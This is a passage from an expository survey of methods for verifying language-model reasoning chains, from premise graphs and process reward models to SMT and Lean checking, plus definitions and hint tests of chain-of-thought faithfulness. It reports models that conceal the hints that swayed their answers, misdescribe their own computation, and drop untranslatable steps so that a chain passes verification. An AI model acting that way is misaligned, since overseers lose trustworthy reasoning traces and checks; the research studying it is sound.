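This version makes little use of the graph, since each block's premises are all the blocks before it. The result therefore seems to conflict with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that a verifier does better with selected premises than with all the earlier steps. This may be because Fang and colleagues' verifier stops at the first failure, so its input includes only earlier text that it has approved, while the baseline in the PARC study continues past mistakes and keeps them in its input. The comparison is also rough, because the PARC scores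 come from public replies to reviewers. Different prompts could account for some of the gap.

Working in blocks doesn't remove the false alarms. On the olympiad problems, Llama 3.3 70B found the first error in 57.0 percent of faulty solutions, up from 30.9 percent, but it accepted 64.6 percent of correct solutions, down from 90.0 percent.

### Keeping doubtful steps some of the time

PARC and Graph of Verification turn every judgement into a yes or no before moving on, so a verifier that is only 60 percent sure of step 1 ignores that doubt when it checks step 3. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), a method that carries the doubt forward to later steps.

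ARES relies on an entailment model, which takes some premises and a claim and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the premises support the claim. In the experiments this was usually a language model that chose one of seven labels from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which the researchers converted into numbers. ARES starts with a pool of given facts, such as the prices in Mia's problem. It scores the first step against the pool, then adds the step to the pool with a probability equal to its score. It scores the second step against whatever is now in the pool, and so on to the end. ARES repeats the whole run *N* times and averages the scores. If *A*ₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the pool just before step *k* in run *i*, and *E* is the entailment model, the step's score is:

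$$\hat{\tau}_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E\left(A_k^{(i)},\,s_k\right)$$

Suppose the entailment model gives 4 × 3 = 14 a score of 0.1. The 14 then enters the pool in about one run in ten, and in those runs step 3's total of 19 dollars follows from it and scores 1. In the other runs nothing supports the 19, so step 3 scores 0. Step 3 therefore averages about 0.1, and so does step 4, which depends on it. The remark about the notebook scores 1 in every run. Low scores spread to everything that depends on a bad step, without anyone drawing a premise graph. Unlike PARC's labels, though, the scores don't show whether a step is itself wrong or only relies on an earlier mistake.

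The guarantee concerns the number of runs. Let *τ*ₖ be the average that step *k* would reach after infinitely many runs, and let *m* be the number of steps. Then for any margin *ε* and failure probability *δ*:

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr\left(|\hat{\tau}_k-\tau_k|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } k\right)\ge 1-\delta$$

For Mia's four steps, 220 runs are enough to bring every score within 0.1 of its long-run average with a probability of at least 90 percent. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average of independent samples is far from its expected value, and then adds up the chances of failure over the steps. In the experiments, ARES needed only 3 to 31 percent of the theoretical number of samples, because it can reuse a score whenever the same premises and claim recur.

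This guarantee is much weaker than the title suggests. It limits the error from sampling but not the entailment model's own errors. The theorem holds for any entailment model, even one that gives 4 × 3 = 14 a score of 0.9, in which case steps 1, 3 and 4 would all score about 0.9. The method also assumes that someone else has checked the given facts and that the text is already divided into claims, so it can't locate a mistake within a claim. Nor does the theorem cover the cut-off below which a score counts as an error, which You and colleagues chose by trying values on labelled examples.

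ARES did best on chains where removing one rule made every step from that point on unsound. You and colleagues built these chains from made-up rules, such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG". They scored the methods by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on sound and unsound steps. With GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, ARES stayed at 89 percent or above on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 30 and 40 percent.

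ARES's advantage almost disappeared on two existing benchmarks. On PRMBench, a set of solutions with planted errors, ARES scored 64.0 percent and a single prompt that judged the whole chain scored 64.3. On DeltaBench, which contains long chains, ARES scored 70.8 percent and checking each step against all earlier steps scored 69.9. You et al. attribute this to errors spreading less in these datasets and to annotators not always marking the steps that inherited an error.

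### Training a verifier on reasoning graphs

The methods so far use models that were not trained specifically to check chains, except for one trained scorer that You and colleagues also tried inside ARES. In *LCoT-GV*, Jaulmes and Alam (2026) instead train a small graph attention network on graphs of long chains. They split each chain at words such as "So" and "Wait", which often mark a turn in the reasoning. A classifier then decides whether earlier passages support or contradict each new step, and each step gets at most three support arrows and two contradiction arrows. The network learns how much weight to give each step's neighbours when it combines information across the graph.

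Jaulmes and Alam collected 8,000 chains from three reasoning models, half with right answers and half with wrong ones, on mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, and kept a fifth of them for testing. The network learns to predict whether the final answer is right, without labels for individual steps, so a chain that reaches the right answer through a bad step counts as a good example. Its output is a single prediction for the whole chain and doesn't show where a mistake is.

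Accuracy averaged 77 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It was highest on programming, at about 88 percent, and lowest on general knowledge and MATH. On MATH, the method did worse than a classifier that used only the length of the chain. For chains from QwQ-32B, the graph method scored 70.6 percent and the length classifier scored 75.8.

Jaulmes and Alam also tested how much the shape of the graph contributes. When they replaced the text of the steps with structural facts, such as how many arrows enter and leave each one, average accuracy fell to between 53 and 55 percent. Only programming stayed well above chance, at 66 to 70 percent. These results suggest that the network learns mostly from the text of the steps, and that a chain's shape alone reveals little about whether its answer is right. They don't count against using premise graphs to choose what a verifier reads.

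### Process reward models

A process reward model is a language model trained to score individual reasoning steps, usually without an explicit premise graph. Early versions read the question and the chain so far, then output a score for the latest step. Newer, generative versions write an analysis of the step before they judge it. Without a graph, both kinds have to infer which earlier statements the step depends on.

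Training a process reward model requires labels for steps, which are expensive if experts write them. A cheaper way is to let a model continue from a step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Hard2Verify* that process reward models therefore measure whether a step could lead to a right answer, not whether it is correct. If a model often noticed the error in 4 × 3 = 14 and recovered, this count would give the step a high score. The objection applies less to models trained on expert labels, and those labels still seem to matter. In a comparison of training methods, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a process reward model trained on substitute "pseudo-labels" did very badly on ProcessBench.

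*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao et al., 2026) presents a generative model that checks each step by reading the question, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the current step and all the later steps. It includes the later steps because a detour that looks odd at first sometimes proves useful later. You et al. disagree, and list independence from later steps among the requirements for a good error detector. On ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter version of GPRM reached an average F1 of 75.8, compared with 74.3 for GenPRM-7B, an earlier generative model, and 31.5 for Math-Shepherd-7B, an older model that only returns scores. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model given a suitable prompt, scored 87.9.

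The average does not distinguish between two kinds of mistake. On the olympiad problems, GPRM-14B found the first error in 70.8 percent of faulty solutions and missed or misplaced it in the rest. It accepted 77.4 percent of correct solutions and wrongly rejected the others.

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, partly because the benchmarks treat inherited mistakes differently. In Mia's faulty chain, ProcessBench tests only whether a verifier finds the first error, step 1. Pandit and colleagues also count any step derived from a mistake as wrong, which adds steps 3 and 4. *LeanPRM* (2026), which presents a verifier trained with help from the proof assistant Lean, labels every step after the first error incorrect, so even the true remark about the notebook would be marked incorrect. The paper avoids PRMBench's default score because that score marks only the erroneous steps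 themselves.

Scores drop sharply on harder material. For Hard2Verify, mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 for finding the first error on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. At judging every step, the six process reward models scored between 12.9 and 60.3 on balanced F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct and incorrect steps. GPT-5 scored 85.8 with a prompt alone, but GPT-4.1 scored 24.7, so prompting is not an advantage in itself. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct.

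Newer models have not clearly improved on GPT-5's result. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports a balanced F1 of 83.9 for GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark, with a different prompt.

A verifier can also reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell valid proofs from invalid ones in advanced mathematics, and grades the explanations they give. Requiring a sound explanation lowered the average balanced F1 by 9.0 points, and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached only 65.1. Some verifiers had rejected a flawed proof without identifying what was wrong with it.

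## Translating steps into logic and running a solver

A logic solver applies fixed rules, so its result depends only on the formulas it is given, whereas a language model's judgement of a step can change with the wording of the prompt. Solvers need formal input, so a language model first has to translate each step from English into a formal language. This task is known as autoformalisation, and most of the difficulties with solvers start in this translation.

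### Entailment, contradiction and satisfiability

A set of formulas is satisfiable if some choice of values makes all of them true. For example, "*x* is greater than 3" and "*x* is less than 5" are satisfiable because *x* could be 4. If the second formula were "*x* is less than 2", no value would work. Facts entail a step if every choice of values that makes the facts true also makes the step true. They contradict the step if no choice of values makes both the facts and the step true.

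We can answer both questions by checking satisfiability. To test whether some facts entail a step, we add the step's negation to the facts. If the result is unsatisfiable, the facts cannot all be true while the step is false, so the step follows.

An SMT solver is a program that answers such questions. The letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories", and the theories are built-in rules for things like whole numbers, so nobody has to explain subtraction to the solver. This is the query for step 4 of Mia's chain, written in SMT-LIB, a standard language for these solvers:

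```
(declare-const paid Int)
(declare-const total Int)
(declare-const change Int)
(assert (= paid 20))                 ; from the question
(assert (= total 17))                ; from step 3
(assert (= change (- paid total)))   ; what "change" means
(assert (not (= change 3)))          ; the opposite of step 4
(check-sat)                          ; result: unsat
```

The first three assertions force the change to be 3, and the fourth forbids it. The solver returns "unsat", which proves the step.

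The third assertion appears nowhere in the problem or the chain. Without it, the solver would return "sat", because nothing would connect the change to the other two amounts and it could just as well be 0 dollars. Step 4 would then be neither entailed nor contradicted. To tell all the cases apart, we need two queries, one with the step and one with its opposite:

| Facts plus the step | Facts plus its opposite | Result |
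|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The facts entail the step |
| Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | The facts contradict the step |
| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Neither |
| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The facts contradict one another |

The last row matters because contradictory facts entail every statement. Given such facts, a program that ran only the second query would count any step as proved, including a false one.

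### VeriCoT: supplying the missing premises

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, use the SMT solver Z3 to check chains about law, biomedicine and logic puzzles. Their method, VeriCoT, keeps a growing set of accepted formulas and puts each step through four stages:

1. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translates the step into SMT-LIB. It reuses names from earlier formulas and declares new ones if it has to. If several attempts fail, the step is untranslatable.
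2. Z3 tests whether the accepted formulas contradict the new one. If they do, the step is a contradiction.
3. Z3 tests whether the accepted formulas entail the new one. If they do, the step passes and its formula joins the set.
4. If neither is the case, the model proposes premises from the question, the source text or common sense, and translates them too. VeriCoT discards any that conflict with the accepted formulas. If the rest are enough to entail the step, it passes. Otherwise it is ungrounded.

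In one of the paper's examples, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The solver can't derive the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" from his birth year alone because it has no definition of age. The model therefore supplies the commonsense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The next step is that children aged 18 or under who live with a parent qualify. This follows from the source document, which gives the benefit to everyone under 21 who lives with a parent.

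Step 4 of Mia's chain would pass in the same way once the model supplied the meaning of "change". But a model that looks for premises to support a step can also find them for a bad step. Suppose step 3 gave the total as 20 dollars. That would follow if the shop added 3 dollars of tax, and the accepted formulas don't rule out a tax.

The solver checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises, so Feng and colleagues add an optional check in which a language model judges the premises themselves. It checks whether the source text supports each premise attributed to it, and whether each commonsense premise is acceptable in context. The judges accepted 87 to 96 percent of the source premises and 84 to 93 percent of the commonsense ones, depending on the dataset. They rated only 77 to 81 percent of the commonsense premises as necessary for the step.

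### How many chains pass

The researchers tested VeriCoT on three datasets. ProofWriter has puzzles made of short invented facts and rules, the SARA part of LegalBench has questions about tax law, and BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts as the source. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Dataset | Chains | Passed (%) | Right answers, all chains (%) | Right answers, passing chains (%) | Right answers, failing chains (%) |
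|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 45.2 | 75.8 | 94.1 | 61 |
| BioASQ | 340 | 25.3 | 81.4 | 84.3 | 80 |
| LegalBench (SARA) | 367 | 15.2 | 80.0 | 87.0 | 79 |

On ProofWriter, a pass is good evidence that the answer is right. On the other two datasets, only about 86 and 56 chains passed, and the differences in accuracy between passing and failing chains are small enough that they could be due to chance. Most of the failing chains had right answers, so a failure is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. These figures test the method only indirectly, because they measure whether answers are right, while the method is meant to find bad steps.

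Premise generation accounts for most of the passes. Without it, 3.3 percent of chains passed on ProofWriter, 2.9 percent on BioASQ and 0.6 percent on SARA. Ordinary chains evidently leave so much unstated that a strict solver would reject nearly all of them.

Ungrounded steps were the most common kind of failure. In one ProofWriter puzzle, the model wrote that the mouse eats the tiger "and no other eating relationships exist". The second claim was unnecessary, and it was false because the puzzle also includes the fact that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT found no support for the claim and rejected the step as ungrounded. It did not label the step contradictory because the sentence about the rabbit was not among the accepted formulas. The contradiction test covers only what the system has already translated, so the reported error type can be misleading.

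In one BioASQ reasoning chain, the contradiction test found a conflict that a reader could easily miss. The chain stated that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, then concluded that the channels are permeable to large therapeutic molecules. The formulas conflict when combined with the commonsense premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons.

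### Using the result to correct and train models

When a chain failed, the researchers showed the model its steps, the formulas, the premises and the errors, and asked for a revision. With the premise judge included, the share of chains that passed rose from 45.2 to 60.6 percent on ProofWriter, from 25.3 to 36.9 percent on BioASQ and from 15.2 to 23.0 percent on SARA. Answer accuracy changed little, falling by about 2 points on ProofWriter and 1 on BioASQ, and rising by 1 on SARA.

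Models can make a chain pass by deleting steps that can't be translated into logic. In one tax-law chain, the model wrote that "there might be jurisdictional implications" because the employer was American. VeriCoT couldn't translate a possibility into its logic, so the model dropped the remark and the revised chain passed. The remark wasn't needed for the answer, but a lawyer might have wanted to see it.

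Feng and colleagues also used VeriCoT to choose training examples for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on Claude's verified chains gave 51.1 percent accuracy on ProofWriter, compared with 47.3 percent for randomly chosen chains. On BioASQ the figures were 79.7 and 78.5 percent, a difference of about four questions. The researchers suggest that verified chains contain more right answers, which would make the method most useful where nobody knows the answers in advance. They then trained the model to prefer chains that passed verification over chains that failed on the same question. This raised the share of passing chains by about 4 points on each dataset but hardly changed accuracy.

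### "Prove What You Can": keeping only what the prover accepts

Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, handle missing premises and failed translations differently. They have the model write a proof tree, in which each derived claim cites the statements it rests on, and then answer "true", "false" or "uncertain". A language model translates each claim and its cited support into first-order logic, which has variables, relations and words like "all" and "some". Prover9, an automated theorem prover, then tries to derive the claim from the support.

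If Prover9 finds a proof, the method counts the claim as validated. If the translation fails or Prover9 finds no proof, the method leaves the claim out and draws no conclusion from the failure. This is sensible, because a missing proof can mean that the claim is wrong, the translation is wrong or the prover ran out of time.

Canoğlu and Qara tested five models, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3, on four sets of logic problems. On the three that allow "uncertain" as an answer, 93 percent of the derived claims passed. The share of a tree that passed also gave some indication of whether the model's own answer was right:

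| Dataset | Right answers, partly validated trees (%) | Right answers, fully validated trees (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (written by experts) | 78.5 | 87.4 |
| ProofWriter | 65.5 | 91.3 |
| ProverQA (6 to 9 reasoning steps) | 57.1 | 65.3 |

On ProverQA, about a third of fully validated trees came with a wrong answer. The models' usual mistake was to stop early. On problems whose answer was true or false, they answered "uncertain" 47.4 percent of the time and chose the opposite answer only 1.4 percent of the time. The trees behind those "uncertain" answers were about half as long as the trees behind correct answers, but nearly as many were fully validated (71 percent versus 75 percent). The prover tests each claim against its support, so it cannot detect claims the model left out.

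The method therefore has a repair stage for "uncertain" answers, in which Prover9 tries to prove the statement in question, then its negation, from the problem's premises and the validated claims. Average accuracy rose from 65.0 to 78.8 percent on ProverQA, from 82.3 to 88.4 on FOLIO and from 87.4 to 96.8 on ProofWriter.

Most of that gain comes from simply giving the problem to a prover. Repair without the model's claims still reached 77.0 percent on ProverQA and 86.9 percent on FOLIO, and it did slightly better than the full method on ProofWriter. Validation matters more for keeping bad claims out. When the researchers let in every claim, including those that had failed validation, accuracy on ProofWriter fell to 93.1 percent.

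Prover9 rejected 2.8 percent of steps that apply a single if-then rule, 21.5 percent of steps that combine several inferences, and 28.7 percent of paraphrases. Some of the rejected steps were fine. In one problem, every restaurant popular with locals has a rating above 9, and the model applied this rule to Subway. Prover9 rejected the step because there was no premise that Subway is a restaurant. VeriCoT would probably have supplied that premise and passed the step. VeriCoT's result is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the reasoning makes sense, but Canoğlu and Qara's method avoids the risk of inventing a premise to make a bad step pass.

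The solver also checks each claim without considering whether it rejected the claims cited in support. In the same problem, Prover9 accepted three later claims that rested, directly or indirectly, on the two it had rejected. On FOLIO, 12.8 percent of the accepted claims cited a rejected one. Mukherjee and colleagues' method would mark claims that depend on rejected ones as accumulation errors, but in this problem that would add three rejections based on two that were already doubtful.

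### Safe: proving steps in Lean

First-order provers and SMT solvers work poorly on much of ordinary mathematics. Mathematicians who want machine-checked proofs more often use a proof assistant such as Lean. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small trusted program checks the proof.

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) turns each step of a solution into a Lean theorem. GPT-4o writes the theorem statement, with the earlier results as assumptions and the step's claim as the conclusion. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, tries up to 16 times to prove it, and Lean checks the attempts. Each step ends in one of four states: no verification needed, translation failed, proof accepted by Lean, or no proof found.

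In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the step gives the original price as $36. The theorem's assumptions are that the sale price is $14.40 and that it equals 0.4 times the original price, and its conclusion is that the original price is $36. The proof is three short lines.

About 71 percent of the 43,652 steps became valid Lean statements, and the prover proved 81 percent of those. But a step's outcome only weakly predicts whether its chain reaches the right answer. Of the proved steps, 56.7 percent came from chains with a right answer, compared with 40.4 percent of the steps for which the prover found no proof.

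Liu, Yuan and colleagues therefore score a chain on its whole sequence of states, rather than rejecting it for one unproved step. They train a very small neural network to distinguish the sequences of good and bad chains, and combine its score with that of a process reward model. When they used the combined score to choose the best of five solutions by Llama 3.1 8B to problems from MATH, accuracy was 60.0 percent, compared with 58.1 percent for the best process reward model and 55.1 percent for the Lean-based score alone. With GPT-4o's solutions, the gain over the process reward model was 0.6 percentage points.

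Part of the gain comes from using two scorers. A process reward model combined with an ordinary answer-scoring model reached 59.6 percent on the same Llama solutions. Checking each step with Lean also takes four to eight times as many model queries as using a process reward model. Lean's main advantage here is that a successful check produces a proof that anyone can run again, which a neural network's score does not provide.

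### The solver only checks the translation

A solver can prove that a formula follows from other formulas, but it can't check whether the formulas mean the same as the original sentences. Suppose Mia's chain contains the error 4 × 3 = 14 and the translating model writes 12 instead of 14. The solver will prove the corrected formula, and the false step will be marked as proven. A translation error can also make a correct step fail. If the translator had set the shirt's sale price to 0.6 times the original, the original price would come out as 24 dollars, and the solver would find no proof of the step.

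Even Feng and colleagues' own example is slightly wrong. They write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the chain had claimed Charlie was at most 15. But the formula for their premise only limits his age to at most 2023 minus 2005, or 18. He could therefore be 10, so "at most 15" is consistent with the formulas, though they don't entail it. The English premise sounds like a rule for working out someone's age, but the formula only gives an upper limit.

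Canoğlu and Qara describe a case in which a mistranslation changed the answer. In a ProverQA problem, one rule is that people can express themselves if they either think outside the box or bring joy to adults. The dataset uses "either ... or" to mean one but not both, but GPT-5 Nano's translation allowed both. Other premises establish that Michelle thinks outside the box and cannot express herself. These premises are consistent with the intended rule if she also brings joy to adults, because the rule then doesn't apply to her, but they contradict the translated rule. Since contradictory premises entail everything, Prover9 could prove the first statement it tried, "Michelle is creative", and the system changed its answer from "uncertain" to "true", when the right answer was "false".

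Contradictory formulas were the main cause of bad repairs. Of the 378 answers that the method changed, 52 ended up wrong, and 41 of those rested on contradictory formulas. Another 28 rested on contradictory formulas but ended up right by luck. If the system refused to change an answer whenever the formulas contradicted one another, the share of changes that are correct on ProverQA would rise from 78.4 to 96.4 percent, but overall accuracy would fall by 1.5 points because the system would lose its lucky answers. Anyone who judged the method by accuracy alone would therefore leave the flaw in place. VeriCoT partly guards against this problem by testing each new formula and premise against the accepted set before adding it.

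All three groups accept the objection and try to reduce its effect. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove only that the translated chain follows from the inferred premises, not that the original chain or the premises are correct. They note that it at least lists the premises in plain language, so a person can inspect them. Canoğlu and Qara translate one claim at a time so that a bad formula spoils one check instead of the whole problem. Translating each problem all at once averaged 77.5 percent on FOLIO, about 11 points below their full method, but worked slightly better on ProofWriter, where the sentences are simple. Liu, Yuan and colleagues use their small network to learn how much weight to give an unproved step.

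These measures help, but they don't show how often a translation is wrong. Liu, Yuan and colleagues estimated this by having GPT-4o-mini compare 30,809 Lean statements with the original steps. It rated 80.9 percent of the translations good and 18.6 percent poor. If that is roughly right, nearly one in five formulas matches its step poorly, which is too many to treat a proof of the formula as a proof of the step. The estimate also comes from a prompted language model, the kind of judge that solvers were supposed to replace. Still, comparing a sentence with a formula is a narrower task than judging an argument, and a person can settle a disputed case by reading the formula.

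### Typed chain of thought

A model could avoid some translation errors by writing its steps in a restricted form from the start. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) does this with types, the labels that programming languages use to keep different kinds of data apart. This relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence, which matches each proposition to a type and each proof to a program of that type. Checking a proof then means checking that the program's types fit together, which is also how Lean checks proofs.

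Perrier's system is much simpler than Lean. GPT-5 writes each step with a named rule, such as "Compute-Mul: 4 × 3 = 12" or "Compute-Add: 12 + 5 = 17". A program then checks that the inputs have the right types and units. For example, it can multiply a number of pens by a price in dollars to get dollars, and add dollars to dollars, but it can't add 4 pens to 3 dollars. Steps that pass are added to a graph. The system certifies a chain only if enough of its steps pass and a path in the graph leads from the figures in the question to the answer.

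Type checking and a solver catch different kinds of mistakes. Type checking alone would accept 4 × 3 = 14, because 14 dollars is still an amount in dollars. It would also accept a chain that used the price of the pens where it needed the price of the notebook. A model that misreads the question can still write correctly typed steps.

Perrier tested the system on 199 GSM8K problems, with three attempts at each. The system took a vote among the certified attempts and gave no answer if there were none. It answered 69.8 percent of the problems correctly with a lenient threshold and 54.3 percent with a strict one, while GPT-5 answered 19.6 percent correctly when it wasn't allowed to write any steps. This comparison can't separate the effect of the types from the effect of writing out steps. In Liu, Yuan and colleagues' tests, the older GPT-4o solved 95.0 percent of GSM8K problems with an ordinary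 chain and no checks. The typed system's total is low almost entirely because it left problems unanswered, including 59 under the lenient threshold. It got about 139 of the other 140 right, so a certificate was a good sign of a correct answer on these easy problems.

Perrier goes further and calls a well-typed chain "a strong, verifiable certificate of its computational faithfulness". The experiment doesn't support that, since a model that had recalled Mia's change could write the same typed steps. Canoğlu and Qara are more careful and say they do not treat a validated claim as a faithful account of the model's internal reasoning.

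## What faithfulness means and how it is measured

Perrier's disagreement with Canoğlu and Qara is hard to settle while the word "faithfulness" has no fixed meaning. Papers on language-model reasoning use it for at least three properties, which come apart in Mia's problem (pens at 3 dollars, a notebook at 5, a 20-dollar note):

| What the model does | Faithful: did the steps produce the answer? | Valid: does each step follow? | Grounded: does the problem support each step? |
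|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the answer 3 and writes correct sums around it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writes 4 × 3 = 14 and works on from the 14 | Yes | No | No |
| Takes the notebook's price to be 4 dollars and works on from that | Yes | Yes, given the wrong price | No |

### The causal sense

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four requirements for a faithful chain:

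- **Causal relevance.** Changing a step can change the answer. If the model gives the same answer after someone replaces a step with its negation, the step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer results from the stated reasoning, and not from some other cause that the steps merely accompany.
- **Completeness.** The chain mentions every factor that made an important difference. It need not describe every internal operation.
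- **Soundness.** The reasoning meets the standards of its subject, such as logic or law.

In one of their examples, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimetres, and the prompt includes a false hint that these sum to 32. The model might copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. Its written steps would then appear to produce an answer that came from the hint.

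As an example of incompleteness, they cite Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, the method taught in school.

Barez and colleagues write that soundness, the fourth requirement, is not strictly required, because a model can reason incorrectly, but they then call all four requirements "jointly necessary". If soundness is necessary, a model that writes 4 × 3 = 14 and continues from 14 is unfaithful, even though its chain describes exactly what it did. Their one-sentence summary is better because it separates faithfulness from validity. Under that summary, a faithful chain must identify the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the answer.

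The definition matters in practice because many researchers assume that chains are faithful. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers from excerpts. By its classification, the method or safety argument in 217 of them depended on the chain accurately describing the model's computation.

### The logical sense

In their benchmark *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) use "causality" for a logical property, namely that each step follows logically from the steps before it. "Coverage" means that no essential inference is missing. They took 450 chains in which human annotators had approved every step, and had a language model replace one middle step in each with a plausible but illogical version.

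Three models then judged the steps. OpenAI's o4-mini flagged 92.0 percent of the altered steps and 10.4 percent of the original ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged 94.7 percent of the altered steps, but also 29.6 percent of the original ones. Finding the bad step in a whole chain was harder, and the best judge, o4-mini, found it 68.0 percent of the time. The judges were also poor at noticing gaps. After the researchers deleted 70 percent of the middle steps, the average coverage score was still about 3 out of 4.

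These results are useful evidence about checking validity, but they can't show what caused an answer. A second model wrote each altered step and inserted it into a finished chain, so the steps after it were not derived from it. Coverage also differs from Barez and colleagues' completeness, because a chain can contain every inference needed to justify an answer and still omit the hint that prompted it. Mittal and Arike themselves note that *FaithCoT-Bench* uses "faithfulness" to mean a match with the model's internal computation.

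Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, define "intra-chain faithfulness" as logical dependence between steps together with correct content. Their method splits a chain of *L* steps after step *i* and has a model write another continuation that contains a planted error of type *e*. The model then chooses between the original continuation and the flawed one. Let *w*ᵢ,ₑ be 1 if it prefers the original and 0 if it does not. With *E* as the set of error types, the score is the share of comparisons that the original wins:

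$$\mathcal{F}=\frac{1}{(L-1)\,|E|}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\sum_{e\in E}w_{i,e}$$

A model wrote both continuations, so the judge can't simply favour text in its own style. Sun and colleagues call the score an average causal effect, and it does estimate how a planted error affects the judge's preference. It doesn't measure how a step affects the model's answer.

The method works reasonably well for picking good chains. Sun and colleagues multiply the score by a second score, which measures how confident the model is that the chain leads to the right answer, and choose the chain with the highest product. With GPT-4o-mini on a set of competition problems, 86.6 percent of the answers chosen this way were right, compared with 78.7 percent for an ordinary chain. But in one case a chain lost marks for mentioning, while working out a power of 1, that any number to the power of 0 is 1. Like step 2 of Mia's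 chain, the remark is off the path to the answer. It makes the chain untidy, but not invalid or unfaithful in the causal sense.

### Groundedness

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) explicitly distinguishes "process faithfulness", whether a chain reflects the model's actual reasoning, from "context faithfulness", whether the supplied text supports each step. A step passes the paper's test for context faithfulness if the text states its claims or if they follow validly from it. If a model ignored the supplied text, relied on a fact from its training and wrote that fact down, the step would therefore fail this test even though it accurately described the model's process.

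Pham and colleagues' test set contains 437 reasoning chains. Four trained annotators labeled them, and a fifth person settled disagreements. Of the chains with at least one unsupported step, 49.5 percent still reached the right answer. The researchers chose chains on which language-model judges disagreed, so the figure is weak evidence of how common such cases are in ordinary use.

Their definition also includes some of the logical sense of faithfulness, because it counts bad deductions as failures, along with invented facts. They keep the two kinds of failure separate, so someone fixing a system that misquotes its sources can tell that the problem is not its logic.

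### What a judge's faithfulness score reflects

Many evaluations ignore these distinctions and ask a language model to rate a chain's faithfulness on a scale. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to score each chain from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. It defines faithfulness as internal consistency "without hidden shortcuts". The scores for faithfulness, coherence and utility had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another, where 1 would mean they ranked the chains identically. Factuality correlated less with the other three, at 0.35 to 0.61.

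Pathak and colleagues conclude that the three closely related scores capture a single dimension of logical quality. The correlations alone don't prove this, since well-organised chains might also tend to be faithful. But the judge is given only the text, so it can't detect a shortcut that doesn't appear there.

The judge also receives the correct answer, which could raise or lower all three scores together, much as a certified answer swayed the verifiers in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study. The three scores probably reflect one overall impression. Pathak and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with ten human annotators and found a rank correlation of 0.73. Like the judge, the annotators rated written traces, so their agreement supports the score as a measure of how good the reasoning looks.

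### Hint tests

Finding out what caused an answer requires changing a possible cause. In a hint test, the experimenter asks the same question with and without a cue that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option when the cue is present, the cue probably influenced it, and a complete chain of reasoning should mention the cue.

Turpin and colleagues popularised the method in 2023. In one version, they arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern but never mentioned it in their explanations, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on newer reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1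 about 39 percent.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions about general and scientific knowledge. Excluding hints that only reordered the options, models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reasoning chain acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it.

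Young also used a second classifier, which first looked for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models. The two classifiers often disagreed:

| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Acknowledged, keywords and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
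| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |
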